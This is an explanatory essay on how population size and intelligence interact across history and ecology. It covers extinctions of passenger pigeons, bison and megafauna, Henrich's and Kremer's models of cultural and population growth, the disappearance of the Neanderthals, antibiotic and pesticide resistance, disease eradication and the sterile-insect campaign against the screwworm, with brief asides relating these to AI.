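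Animals can survive well at either end of this trade-off. Birds that live all year in harsh, changeable places tend to have large brains, which may help them cope when conditions change. But *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that grouse live in such places without especially large brains. Fast breeding doesn't always help introduced species. Sol and colleagues found no effect of yearly offspring number on whether introduced mammals succeeded. Brood size made no significant difference among the birds Wang and Liu studied, although the number of offspring did matter among the fish Drake studied.

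Humans are the major exception, but they became so numerous only recently, with the help of farming and medicine, which people had to invent and pass on.

### Abundant species that people destroyed

Numbers alone did not protect the passenger pigeon from humans, a more intelligent species. Most estimates put its North American population at 3 to 5 billion before people slaughtered it. The United States had about 5 million people in 1800, so there were more than 500 pigeons per person.

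Passenger pigeons nested in enormous colonies, which protected them from hawks and foxes that could eat only a small share of the birds before the breeding season ended. This defence failed in the second half of the 19th century, when professional hunters learned of new colonies by telegraph, travelled to them by train, and sent barrels of dead birds back to the cities. Hunters killed more than a million birds at one nesting site near Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878. People were also cutting down the forests that supplied the pigeons with acorns and beechnuts. A pair usually raised only one chick at a time, so the population could not replace such losses. The last known bird died in Cincinnati Zoo in 1914.

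In Lanchester's equations, a side that can't kill its opponents has a strength of zero, however large it is. Pigeons could not harm hunters, so the size of the flock affected only how long the killing took. Large flocks made hunting easier, because one trip could supply thousands of birds. Extinction may also have come faster because pigeons adapted to breeding in huge colonies did badly in small groups, which is the same reason that small introductions fail. This would explain why the species kept declining after it became too rare to be worth hunting commercially.

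Most estimates put the bison population at 30 to 60 million before the great hunts. Native peoples had hunted bison for thousands of years. From about 1871, new tanning methods let factories turn the hides into industrial leather. Hunters with long-range rifles killed millions of bison, and railways carried the hides to market. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter because it deprived Native nations of their food. Drought, cattle diseases and competition from horses probably made the losses worse. In 1889 the zoologist William Hornaday counted only 1,091 survivors. Ranchers and conservationists then bred the species back up to several hundred thousand, most of them now in commercial herds. People control the bison in the full sense, since they nearly exterminated it, then chose to keep it, and now largely decide where it lives and in what numbers.

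The Rocky Mountain locust is less clearly a case of control. In 1875 a single swarm over the Great Plains may have contained trillions of insects. Farmers fought the locusts with fire, poison and horse-drawn traps, to little effect, but the species disappeared within 30 years, and nobody has collected a live one since 1902. The leading explanation is that between outbreaks the locusts retreated to a few river valleys in the northern Rockies, where settlers ploughed, irrigated and grazed the soil in which they laid their eggs. If so, people wiped out the species by accident, by disturbing the small area it depended on between outbreaks. Many other insect pests have survived far more determined attacks, so the locust's disappearance is weak evidence about how easily people can get rid of an abundant insect on purpose.

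Intelligence did not protect two North American parrots any better. The Carolina parakeet had the large brain typical of parrots and once lived from Florida to New York and as far west as Colorado. Dickinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the last wild bird was seen around 1915. The last captive one died in 1918, also in Cincinnati Zoo. The thick-billed parrot disappeared from the American Southwest after heavy hunting, although it survives in Mexico. Conservationists began releasing birds in Arizona in 1986 but had given up on the programme by 1993.

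### The large-mammal extinctions

The killing of pigeons and bison required guns, railways and millions of customers. The extinctions of the last 50,000 years are a better test of what people could do when they were few, because probably only a few million humans were alive even at the end of the last ice age. The species lost included mammoths, giant ground sloths and marsupials the size of a rhinoceros.

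The main evidence that people caused the extinctions of large animals is the order in which the continents lost them. People had settled Australia by about 50,000 years ago, and it was the first to lose most of its large species, within some thousands of years of their arrival. Most of the losses in the Americas came much later, around 13,000 to 11,000 years ago, as people were spreading through both continents. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for far longer, lost the fewest. The American scientist Paul Martin made the best-known case for hunting as the cause from the 1960s onwards, and called the idea "overkill".

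Island extinctions help separate the effects of people from those of climate. Ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after those on the American mainland had died out, and disappeared around the time people reached the islands. People first settled New Zealand roughly 700 years ago, and the moa, giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries. No change in climate explains the timing of these extinctions.

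Climate is a more plausible alternative explanation for the extinctions on the continents. The American extinctions coincided with the end of the last ice age, when temperatures rose, fell sharply and rose again, and forest replaced grassland in many places. Archaeologists have found mammoth and mastodon bones with signs of butchery, but they have found very few sites with such evidence for most of the other animals that disappeared. The Australian sites are so old that the extinctions there are hard to date precisely. Climate could also wipe out a population by itself. Mammoths on St Paul Island, off Alaska, died out about 5,600 years ago, apparently because the lakes they drank from had shrunk, and there is no evidence that people were there.

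Climate alone does not easily explain these extinctions, because most of these animals, or their close ancestors, had lived through many earlier swings between cold and warm periods without losses this large or this concentrated among large species. Climate probably shrank or split up some populations, and people then kept them from recovering. The evidence for a major human role is strong for the world as a whole, but the balance between hunting and climate in North America is still unsettled.

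The lack of kill sites is weaker evidence against the hunting explanation than it seems, because slow breeders can disappear without a massacre. Suppose a species can grow by 4% a year and hunters kill 6% a year on top of its natural deaths. The population shrinks by 2% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice, but a million animals would fall below 100 in less than 500 years. A rabbit population that could grow by half every year would easily replace the same losses. Even a small number of hunters could therefore have been enough, provided they had the weapons, fire and hunting methods that earlier generations had worked out. Large-brained animals such as mammoths were among the most exposed because they bred too slowly to replace those killed by hunters they had not learned to avoid.

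## How human numbers and human intelligence reinforce each other

Mammoth hunters inherited their weapons and methods from earlier generations, so their success is weak evidence of what intelligence alone can do. Clever people can be helpless without such inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. They ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but apparently did not prepare it in the way that stops it from destroying vitamin B1. Both men died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

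In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans have a collective brain, in that a population's know-how depends on both how many people learn from one another and how clever each of them is. In their review of the book, *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) broadly agree with him that accumulated culture, rather than individual "smartness", lets humans dominate most of the creatures around them. AI Impacts lists much the same view as an objection to the second-species argument.

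### How a small population loses skills

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) turns this idea into a mathematical model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians also seem to have lost some technology. At the Rocky Cape archaeological site, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools.

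Henrich assumes that the Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else and asks whether isolation could have been enough. In his model, N people practise a skill, such as making nets, and every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.

The larger a population is, the more skilled its best member tends to be. Henrich models skill with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which β (beta) measures how widely skill varies between people. The best of N people is then, on average, β × ln N above the population's average, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 6.9β for 1,000 people and 9.2β for 10,000.

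Learners copy this person imperfectly. The most common result falls short by α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. A few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. Because the distribution of results has a longer tail on the upper side, the average copy is a little better than the most common one, by ε × β, where ε (epsilon) is about 0.577.

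Adding the best person's lead to the copying loss gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

The population gets better at the skill if the result is positive, and the skill decays if it is negative. The result is zero when N equals e^(α/β − ε), so a skill with a higher ratio α/β is harder to keep. For a ratio of 9, the threshold is about 4,550 learners.

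N counts only the learners who share know-how, so the whole population must be larger than N. Henrich estimates that about 800 of Tasmania's 4,000 people were learners of a typical skill, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise it. The last column of the table applies the same ratio of five people to one learner.

| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | Learners needed | People needed |
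|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | about 400 |
| 7 | 620 | about 3,100 |
| 9 | 4,550 | about 23,000 |
| 11 | 34,000 | about 170,000 |
| 13 | 250,000 | about 1.2 million |

A population of 800 learners could keep any skill with a ratio below about 7.3 and would gradually lose harder ones. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools kept improving slightly while bone tools disappeared. It could also explain why nobody revived the lost skills. A gifted individual might reinvent one, but the next generation would copy it badly and lose it again.

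Numbers matter less and less as they grow, because the model contains the logarithm of N rather than N itself. Each doubling adds the same 0.69β, whether the population goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one billion to two billion. Learners who copied a little more accurately would gain just as much, since lowering α by 0.69β has the same effect as doubling the population. (Copies of an AI model start from identical weights, so they would lose nothing at this step.)

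Large numbers help only a species that is already good at learning from others, which is itself a kind of intelligence. A species that learned so poorly by watching that α/β for some skill was 30 would need about 6 trillion learners to keep that skill, so in practice no population of that species could keep it. Humans all have roughly the same ability to learn, so differences in numbers and contact could explain much of the difference in technology among them.

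### Do larger populations have better tools?

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested whether larger populations have more kinds of tools by counting the kinds of fishing gear that ten Pacific island societies used. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of gear, which fits the idea that extra people add less and less as a population grows.

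Ten societies are a small sample, but *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar pattern in 40 small farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many kinds of tools the groups used to get food and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. The risk of running out of food explained none of the remaining variation.

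Most other tests have not found that larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and only the Pacific study and one of food producers supported population size. In four of the others, the complexity of a group's tools was linked only to environmental risk, such as the danger that a food source will fail. Risk predicts tool complexity particularly well among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024). Even the two positive results could have another cause, because larger societies have more specialists, and someone who spends all day making canoes can master harder techniques.

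Later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that many of the negative studies had measured the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who shares know-how, and a band of 300 that often meets its neighbours may belong to a pool of many thousands. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a small group with good tools must have had more contact. Researchers would need to measure contact directly to settle the matter.

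The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues point out that learners in small societies often copy their parents, and that in simulations where everyone does so, population size makes no difference. Henrich had already allowed for this in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is multiplied by p. With p at 0.1, skills grow or decay a tenth as fast, but the threshold population stays the same. Henrich and colleagues add that people in small societies typically learn from their parents first, then copy someone better if they see one. Henrich's side has the stronger argument, because the objection works only if nobody ever copies a more skilled outsider.

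The Tasmanian case now looks weak. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefact that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making, and these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end to a point. The Tasmanians went on to make things that were harder to produce, including seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters. Henrich had also counted fishing as a lost skill, but he acknowledged a proposal that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that the theory depends little on it.

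Other societies may also have lost technology. People on the Torres Islands, in present-day Vanuatu, must have arrived in seagoing canoes, but by the early 20th century they had only bamboo rafts too flimsy to leave the local islands. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people who lived on islands off northern Australia with little outside contact, had food-getting tools as simple as the Tasmanians'. Henrich contrasts the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar climate but were at least twice as numerous and kept in touch with groups to their north. The Fuegians had bows, several kinds of barbed spear, and bone-tipped arrows that took 14 steps to make. These comparisons make it harder to blame climate for the Tasmanians' simple tools, although each involves only one or two societies.

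Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the group size. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups kept both skills more often and improved them more. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found the reverse with paper planes. Participants who saw one earlier person's work made planes that flew further over successive generations, while those who saw the work of two or four people made no progress, possibly because they had too many designs to keep in mind. In *Reply to Martens* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues say they conclude only that other conditions may be necessary, not that larger populations never help.

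The planes show that the benefit of numbers has a limit, which Henrich's equation leaves out. A larger population offers more people to learn from, but how much a learner gains depends on their ability to find the best of them and understand what they are doing.

### More people produce more ideas, which feed more people

Even if larger populations have better tools, the tools may be part of the reason they are larger. In a 1993 paper on population growth since one million BC, the economist Michael Kremer built a single model in which population size and technology each increase the other.

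Kremer assumes a fixed amount of land, so if the number of workers doubles, each has less land to work and output less than doubles. Output per person is T/Pˢ, where T is the level of technology, P is population, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly crowding reduces output per person. When people have more than they need to live, more of their children survive, so the population grows until output per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people rather than richer ones. If s is one half, doubling T eventually quadruples P.

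Each person also has some small chance of coming up with a useful idea that everyone can use. Kremer therefore makes the growth rate of technology equal to gP, where g stands for how inventive each person is. Since the population follows technology, it grows at a rate of

(g/s) × P

A larger population grows by a larger percentage each year. If a population of 5 million grows by 0.01% a year and doubles in about 7,000 years, a population of 500 million would grow by 1% a year and double in about 70 years.

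In Kremer's model, population size and ability multiply, as numbers and ability do under the linear law of combat, so doubling everyone's inventiveness speeds up progress exactly as much as doubling the population. Population size matters far more than in Henrich's model, where going from one billion people to two adds only a fixed step, because Henrich's learners draw on the one best person while in Kremer's model everyone's ideas add up. Real invention probably falls somewhere in between, since many people often have the same idea and good ideas become harder to find.

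For most of history, world population grew faster as it got larger, which fits Kremer's model. He also found a natural experiment in the rising seas that isolated Tasmania, which separated the Americas from Asia and Australia from New Guinea as well, leaving several populations with little or no contact for about 10,000 years. If they all began with similar technology, the largest should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, on Kremer's figures, Europe, Asia and Africa together had roughly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Technology followed the same order, with Tasmania behind Australia. The people of Flinders Island, a much smaller remnant of the land bridge, died out.

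The order matches the theory, but there are only five landmasses, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had far more wild plants and large animals suited to farming, and much of Australia is desert. Tasmania may even have been more densely populated than mainland Australia. The comparison supports the claim that larger populations speed up invention, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the landmasses was due to population.

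Kremer's feedback has also stopped holding in modern times. If the growth rate kept rising in proportion to population, the population would become infinite in a finite time. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated from past growth that this would happen on 13 November 2026. But the growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people chose to have fewer children as they became richer. Kremer included this change in a later version of his model.

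Humans escaped the trade-off between large brains and large populations because new ideas let their numbers grow, and larger numbers produced more ideas. *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017) adds contact between groups to a computer model of this process. In the model, when two populations combine their inventions and some of the results let the land support more people, even small differences in population size can lead to much larger differences in the number of inventions.

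### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

The encounter between modern humans and Neanderthals is the closest case to a meeting of two highly intelligent species, because Neanderthals also had large brains and a culture they could pass on. They lived in Europe and western Asia from about 400,000 years ago and disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread there from Africa. The two groups interbred, and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

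The traditional explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance is that modern humans were more intelligent. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) used archaeological sites and simulations of past climates to estimate where each group could live. They found that the two groups lived in similar conditions, and attributed the Neanderthals' disappearance to competition. When two groups need the same resources, a small advantage can eventually give one group all of them. But evidence of competition doesn't show whether modern humans' advantage was intelligence.

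Researchers have mostly inferred modern humans' superior intelligence from their tools and art. If Henrich is right, this inference is unsafe, because two equally intelligent populations can have very different technology if one is larger or better connected. He suggested in 2004 that this might explain the differences between Neanderthal and modern human tools. The apparent gap in technology has also narrowed. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) points to growing evidence that Neanderthals used symbols, complex technologies and varied ways of getting food. Archaeologists have also begun to reassess some finds that they had credited to modern humans partly because the finds looked sophisticated.

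Paul Mellars and Jennifer French argued in 2011 that numbers were decisive in modern humans' replacement of Neanderthals. They compared sites in southwestern France from before and after the replacement. From the number of sites, their size, and the density of tools and food remains, they estimated that the population had grown about tenfold. Critics replied that these measures also depend on how long people stayed at a site, how quickly they threw tools away, and how well the remains survived. For example, a population that moved camp more often would leave more sites even if it were no larger.

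The tenfold figure is therefore shaky, but genetic evidence also indicates that Neanderthals were few. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, cite estimates of between 5,000 and 70,000 Neanderthals alive at a time, in small groups that had little contact with each other. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, prefer an estimate of a few thousand and think modern humans were 10 to 100 times as numerous. Small numbers may also have weakened individual Neanderthals, because harmful mutations build up more easily in small, inbred populations. Vaesen and colleagues cite one estimate that such mutations made Neanderthals at least 40% less fit than modern humans, meaning less successful at surviving and reproducing.

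In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki took the standard equations for two species competing for the same resources and added a level of culture for each. In their model, a larger population supports more culture, and more culture lets the population grow or compete better. They found that a small group of modern humans could displace a larger Neanderthal population if they arrived with enough of a cultural lead, even if both species were equally intelligent. The model's weak point is that it assumes this lead without explaining it. Modern humans might have gained it from a larger population in Africa or from better brains.

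Modern humans may have replaced Neanderthals without having any advantage over them. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) simulated Europe as a fixed number of territories, each holding one band of Neanderthals or modern humans. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its place. Neither species is better at anything, but now and then a band of modern humans arrives from Africa.

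With 100 territories, a newly established band has about a 1% chance that its descendants will eventually take over everywhere. After 300 such bands have arrived, the chance that at least one line has taken over is about 95%, if each succeeds or fails independently. If modern humans die out in Europe, more can come from Africa, but no other Neanderthals can replace the last band. With migration in one direction only, modern humans are therefore certain to take over eventually, whatever the size of either population.

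For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, the model is consistent with 12,000 years of coexistence as long as territories changed hands at least about once every 500 years. Its crucial assumption is that migrants came from Africa but Neanderthals did not migrate to Africa. When Kolodny and Feldman allowed equal rates of migration in both directions, the species that began with more bands was more likely to win than its share of the population would suggest, even though neither species fought or invented anything.

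Vaesen and colleagues built a model in 2019 that leaves out competition. They used software that conservation biologists use to assess endangered species, and gave the Neanderthals birth and death rates from modern populations. They then added inbreeding, chance, and the difficulty of finding mates and helpers in a thinly spread population, which biologists call an Allee effect. Inbreeding alone endangered only populations of about 50. But an Allee effect that lengthened the average gap between births from three years to four drove a population of 1,000 extinct within 10,000 years in all ten simulations. Gaps of four years are common among recent hunter-gatherers.

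Nobody has measured how strong Allee effects were among Neanderthals, so the result shows only that small numbers could have been enough to cause their extinction. It also doesn't explain why they disappeared when they did, since their populations had been small for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues answer that a small population can survive for a long time before chance events wipe it out, and that modern humans may have hastened the end by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them. Modern humans would then be partly responsible even if they were not better competitors. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) gives this some support. It reports that Neanderthal numbers fell while the area suited to them stayed the same or grew, and proposes fragmentation as a cause.

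In some places the Neanderthals may have merged with modern humans instead of dying out. Amadei and colleagues calculate that repeated small arrivals of modern humans, followed by interbreeding, could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Their model gives neither species an advantage but treats modern humans as an unlimited supply, so the replacement comes from the difference in numbers. If this happened, modern humans would have "won" by absorbing the last Neanderthals, who would be ancestors of people alive today.

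These models show that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without being more intelligent, but they don't rule out that intelligence played a part. The evidence for small, fragmented Neanderthal populations and for interbreeding is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in intelligence. Most current explanations can also work together, because a smaller group would have had fewer inventions, more inbreeding and less chance of recovering from a bad century.

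Better brains alone also don't easily explain the timing. Modern humans had reached the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, but those early populations seem to have died out, while Neanderthals survived for another 80,000 years. If modern humans already had a decisive advantage in intelligence, it is hard to see why they took so long to replace Neanderthals. Their brains might have changed later in ways that fossils don't reveal, but it is at least as plausible that the population in Africa had grown in the meantime and had learned how to do more.

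## Why microbes and insect pests have not been defeated

People have wiped out large animals on most continents, but they have not eliminated nearly all of the bacteria and insects that harm them, despite trying hard to get rid of many. These species can't plan ahead, but their huge, fast-breeding populations can partly substitute for intelligence, because a big enough population will often include individuals that can survive a new threat before it arrives.

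### How a population adapts without thinking

When a bacterium divides, it copies its DNA, a string of several million chemical letters, and occasionally gets a letter wrong. Most of these mutations have no effect or harm the bacterium. Every so often, one changes the molecule that an antibiotic attacks, so the drug no longer sticks to it. If a patient is taking that drug, the mutant's neighbours die and its descendants take their place. Some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes, so one survivor could have a billion descendants in ten hours.

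No bacterium needs to understand the drug for this to work. A person can reject a bad idea before acting on it, while a bacterial population gets rid of a bad mutation only when the cell carrying it dies. That is very wasteful, but bacteria are cheap to make. (The same process could act on anything that copies itself with small changes, which might one day include AI.)

The mutations that make bacteria resistant to a drug arise before the bacteria are exposed to it. Joshua and Esther Lederberg showed this in 1952 by pressing a piece of velvet onto a dish of bacterial colonies and then stamping it onto fresh dishes that contained an antibiotic. The few colonies that survived were in the same positions on each dish, so they must have come from colonies on the original dish that were already resistant, even though those had never been exposed to the drug.

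A rough calculation shows why resistance is so often present before treatment starts. Suppose a particular one-letter change in its DNA makes a bacterium resistant and happens once in every ten billion copies of that letter. An infection that has grown from one cell to ten billion has copied the letter about ten billion times. The chance that the change never happened is (1 − 10⁻¹⁰) raised to the power of ten billion, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that it happened at least once before treatment. The chance of resistance is often higher, because many different mutations can protect against the same drug.

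In 2016, Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues filmed bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic on a dish more than a metre long. The two ends of the dish held no antibiotic, and the dose rose in steps towards the middle. *E. coli* spread to the edge of each higher dose and stopped until a mutant appeared that could grow in it. The mutant's descendants then spread to the next edge. In less than two weeks, bacteria were growing at about a thousand times the dose that would have stopped their ancestors.

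### Why doctors combine drugs

A population this large rarely produces two changes that have to occur together. If resistance to a second drug requires a different mutation, equally rare and independent of the first, the chance of both arising in a single cell division is one in 10²⁰. A cell can also inherit the first mutation and acquire the second later, which makes double resistance much more likely, but only a few in every billion infections of this size would contain a bacterium resistant to both drugs.

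The patient has to take both drugs at the same time. If a doctor gives the first drug alone, the bacteria resistant to it can multiply to ten billion, and that population probably contains a mutant that also resists the second drug.

In the late 1940s, British doctors found that tuberculosis patients who took streptomycin alone often improved for a few months and then relapsed. In a Medical Research Council trial, resistant bacteria appeared in about two-thirds of the tested patients who took only streptomycin, but in about a tenth of those who also took a second drug. Patients with ordinary tuberculosis now usually start on four drugs. HIV, which mutates far more readily than any bacterium, generally overcame treatment with one or two drugs until doctors began combining three in the mid-1990s.

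The multiplication works only if the mutations are independent, and sometimes they aren't. One mutation can make a bacterium pump several drugs out of its cell. If one drug doesn't reach part of the body, bacteria there face only the other. Bacteria can also pass genes to one another, even between species. In the 1950s, Japanese researchers found dysentery bacteria resistant to four drugs that could pass on all four resistances in a single transfer. A resistance gene that evolved in a harmless soil microbe can thus end up in bacteria infecting a hospital patient on another continent, much as an invention can spread to people who could never have come up with it.

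Selection is also slow when a useful ability needs several changes and the early ones bring little benefit. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks containing citrate, which these bacteria normally can't eat when oxygen is present. Only one population evolved the ability to eat it, after about 31,000 generations. A chemist who wanted that result could plan all the steps in advance, and this ability to plan is the main advantage of intelligence over numbers.

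### Our wits against their genes

In a 2000 essay in *Science*, Joshua Lederberg imagined the future of humans and microbes as a thriller called "Our Wits Versus Their Genes". He worried that microbes evolve so much faster than humans that people have to rely on what they can invent. He didn't think microbes would benefit from destroying humanity, since a microbe that kills its host too fast has nowhere to live.

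Resistance to penicillin spread quickly. At a London hospital, Mary Barber found that about one in seven samples of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, resisted penicillin in 1946. By 1948, more than half did. Chemists responded by developing new antibiotics, but most of the classes that doctors use today come from discoveries made between the 1940s and the 1960s. Many of those classes came from soil microbes, which had evolved to make chemicals that kill other microbes.

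The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that 1.14 million people who died in 2021 would have survived if their drug-resistant bacterial infections had responded to treatment. It estimated that 4.71 million would have survived if they had not had those infections at all. The project expects resistance to cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050 if current trends continue. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics.

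Despite these large numbers, the contest looks more like an expensive stalemate than a victory for bacteria. People live far longer than they did before antibiotics, but they have to keep finding new ones. Deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, while those among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. Vaccines, clean water and better care probably explain most of the fall, because they prevent infections and so expose fewer bacteria to drugs that select for resistance.

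Insects have adapted to poisons in much the same way. Houseflies resistant to the insecticide DDT turned up within a few years of its first wide use, and more than 600 species of insects and related animals now resist at least one pesticide. In 1955 the WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria that relied heavily on spraying houses with DDT. It cleared the disease from many countries, but by 1969 the WHO had given up on worldwide eradication. Mosquitoes had become resistant to DDT, malaria parasites had become resistant to the main drug, and money and political support were running out. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year.

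### Why smallpox and rinderpest were different

People have eradicated only two infectious diseases. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared it eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed most of the cattle in parts of Africa in the 1890s, last appeared in 2001 among wild buffalo in Kenya. Governments declared it eradicated in 2011.

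The smallpox and rinderpest viruses had weaknesses that most microbes lack. Smallpox infected only humans, so animals could not reintroduce it. It caused an easily recognized rash, and patients rarely infected others before they felt ill, which gave health workers time to find a case and vaccinate everyone around it. Survivors were immune for life and did not carry the virus. The vaccine was cheap, worked with one dose and kept well in hot climates. Rinderpest could infect wild animals, but it died out among them when it stopped circulating in cattle, and one vaccine protected against every strain.

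Vaccinators also didn't have to reach everybody. If each patient would infect five others in a population with no immunity, making more than four-fifths of people immune means each patient infects fewer than one other on average, and the disease dies out. Tracing cases often worked against smallpox with even less coverage.

Neither virus evolved resistance to its vaccine, even though both had huge populations. In 2017 the biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read gave two reasons why resistance to vaccines evolves less often than resistance to drugs. A vaccine acts before the virus has multiplied in the body, so there are few mutants that might escape it. It also trains the immune system to attack many parts of the virus at once, so the virus needs several mutations together to escape, as it does with combined drugs.

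Polio meets only some of these conditions. Most infected people have no symptoms, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices. It still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan after almost four decades of eradication efforts.

### How people outnumbered the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, where the larvae eat living flesh. Untreated animals often die. The fly reached Florida in 1933, and ranchers' livestock there had suffered an estimated 1.3 million cases by the end of 1934.

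In 1937 Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), noticed that male screwworms mate many times but females usually mate only once. If a female's one partner were sterile, none of her eggs would hatch. The USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Life and Vision of Edward F. Knipling*, an account by his son, puts the winter density of wild flies at perhaps 25 to 50 per square mile. That was surprisingly sparse, so a factory might be able to breed enough sterile males to outnumber them.

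Knipling (1955), in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*, set out the principles. Let W be the number of wild females, with an equal number of wild males, and S the number of sterile males that people release in each generation. If females choose at random, a fraction W/(W + S) of them mate with a fertile male. Suppose the population would otherwise stay steady, so that each fertile mating produces on average one new breeding female. The next generation then has

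W × W/(W + S)

females. In Knipling's best-known example, W starts at one million and S is always two million. The last column of the table shows, for comparison, an insecticide that kills two-thirds of the flies in every generation.

| Generation | Wild females, with two million sterile males released | Sterile males per wild male | Wild females, with insecticide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
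| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 333,333 |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 111,111 |
| 4 | 1,107 | about 1,800 | 37,037 |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | – | 12,346 |

Insecticide and sterile males work equally well at first. The insecticide always leaves a third of the flies alive, but the sterile males become more effective as the pest gets rarer, because the same two million compete with fewer wild males. *Sex or poison?*, a review of genetic pest control, lists this as an advantage of using sterile males.

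The example optimistically assumes that each fertile mating produces only one breeding daughter, who replaces her mother. If each produced five, the population would grow despite the two million sterile males, reaching nearly 1.7 million females in the next generation and 3.8 million in the one after. If each fertile mating produces r breeding daughters, the population shrinks only when there are more than r − 1 sterile males for every wild one. The table in *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* is consistent with fivefold growth and uses nine million sterile males, which cut a million insects to 500,000, then about 132,000, 9,500, 50 and none. A fast-breeding pest can therefore be eliminated in about the same number of generations, but only with a factory that produces many more sterile males.

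Knipling didn't yet know how to sterilise a fly. According to Van der Vloedt and Klassen's *The development and application of the sterile insect technique (SIT)*, his colleague Raymond Bushland had learned to raise screwworms on ground meat, and the geneticist Hermann Muller had found that X-rays break chromosomes. In 1950 another colleague read an article by Muller and realised that X-rays might sterilise screwworms. In cage tests with nine sterile males for each fertile one, only 10% of females laid fertile eggs, as the model predicts.

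The first field trial, on Sanibel Island off Florida, made about 80% of egg masses sterile but did not eradicate the flies, probably because females that had already mated kept arriving from the mainland. In 1954 the researchers moved to Curaçao, an island 40 miles from Venezuela. Baumhover writes in *A Personal Account of Screwworm Eradication* that his team first released 200 sterile flies per square mile each week and found that only 15% of egg masses were sterile. They then released 800 per square mile. Within seven weeks every egg mass they collected was sterile, and soon they found no egg masses at all.

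The campaign against the screwworm fly began in Florida in 1957 and needed about 50 million sterile flies a week there, compared with fewer than 200,000 on Curaçao. It moved to Texas in 1962 and had cleared the fly from Mexico by the early 1990s. It then continued through Central America to Panama, where regular releases kept out flies from the south. Panama is narrow, so a permanent barrier there needs far fewer sterile flies than one along the US–Mexico border would.

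People beat the screwworm by using their intelligence to manufacture superior numbers, but numbers alone were not enough. Baumhover insists that ranchers also had to keep finding and treating infested wounds. A harsh winter also helped by killing the flies in northern Florida just as the campaign began. Baumhover thinks eradication there might have taken three years instead of less than one if the winter had been mild.

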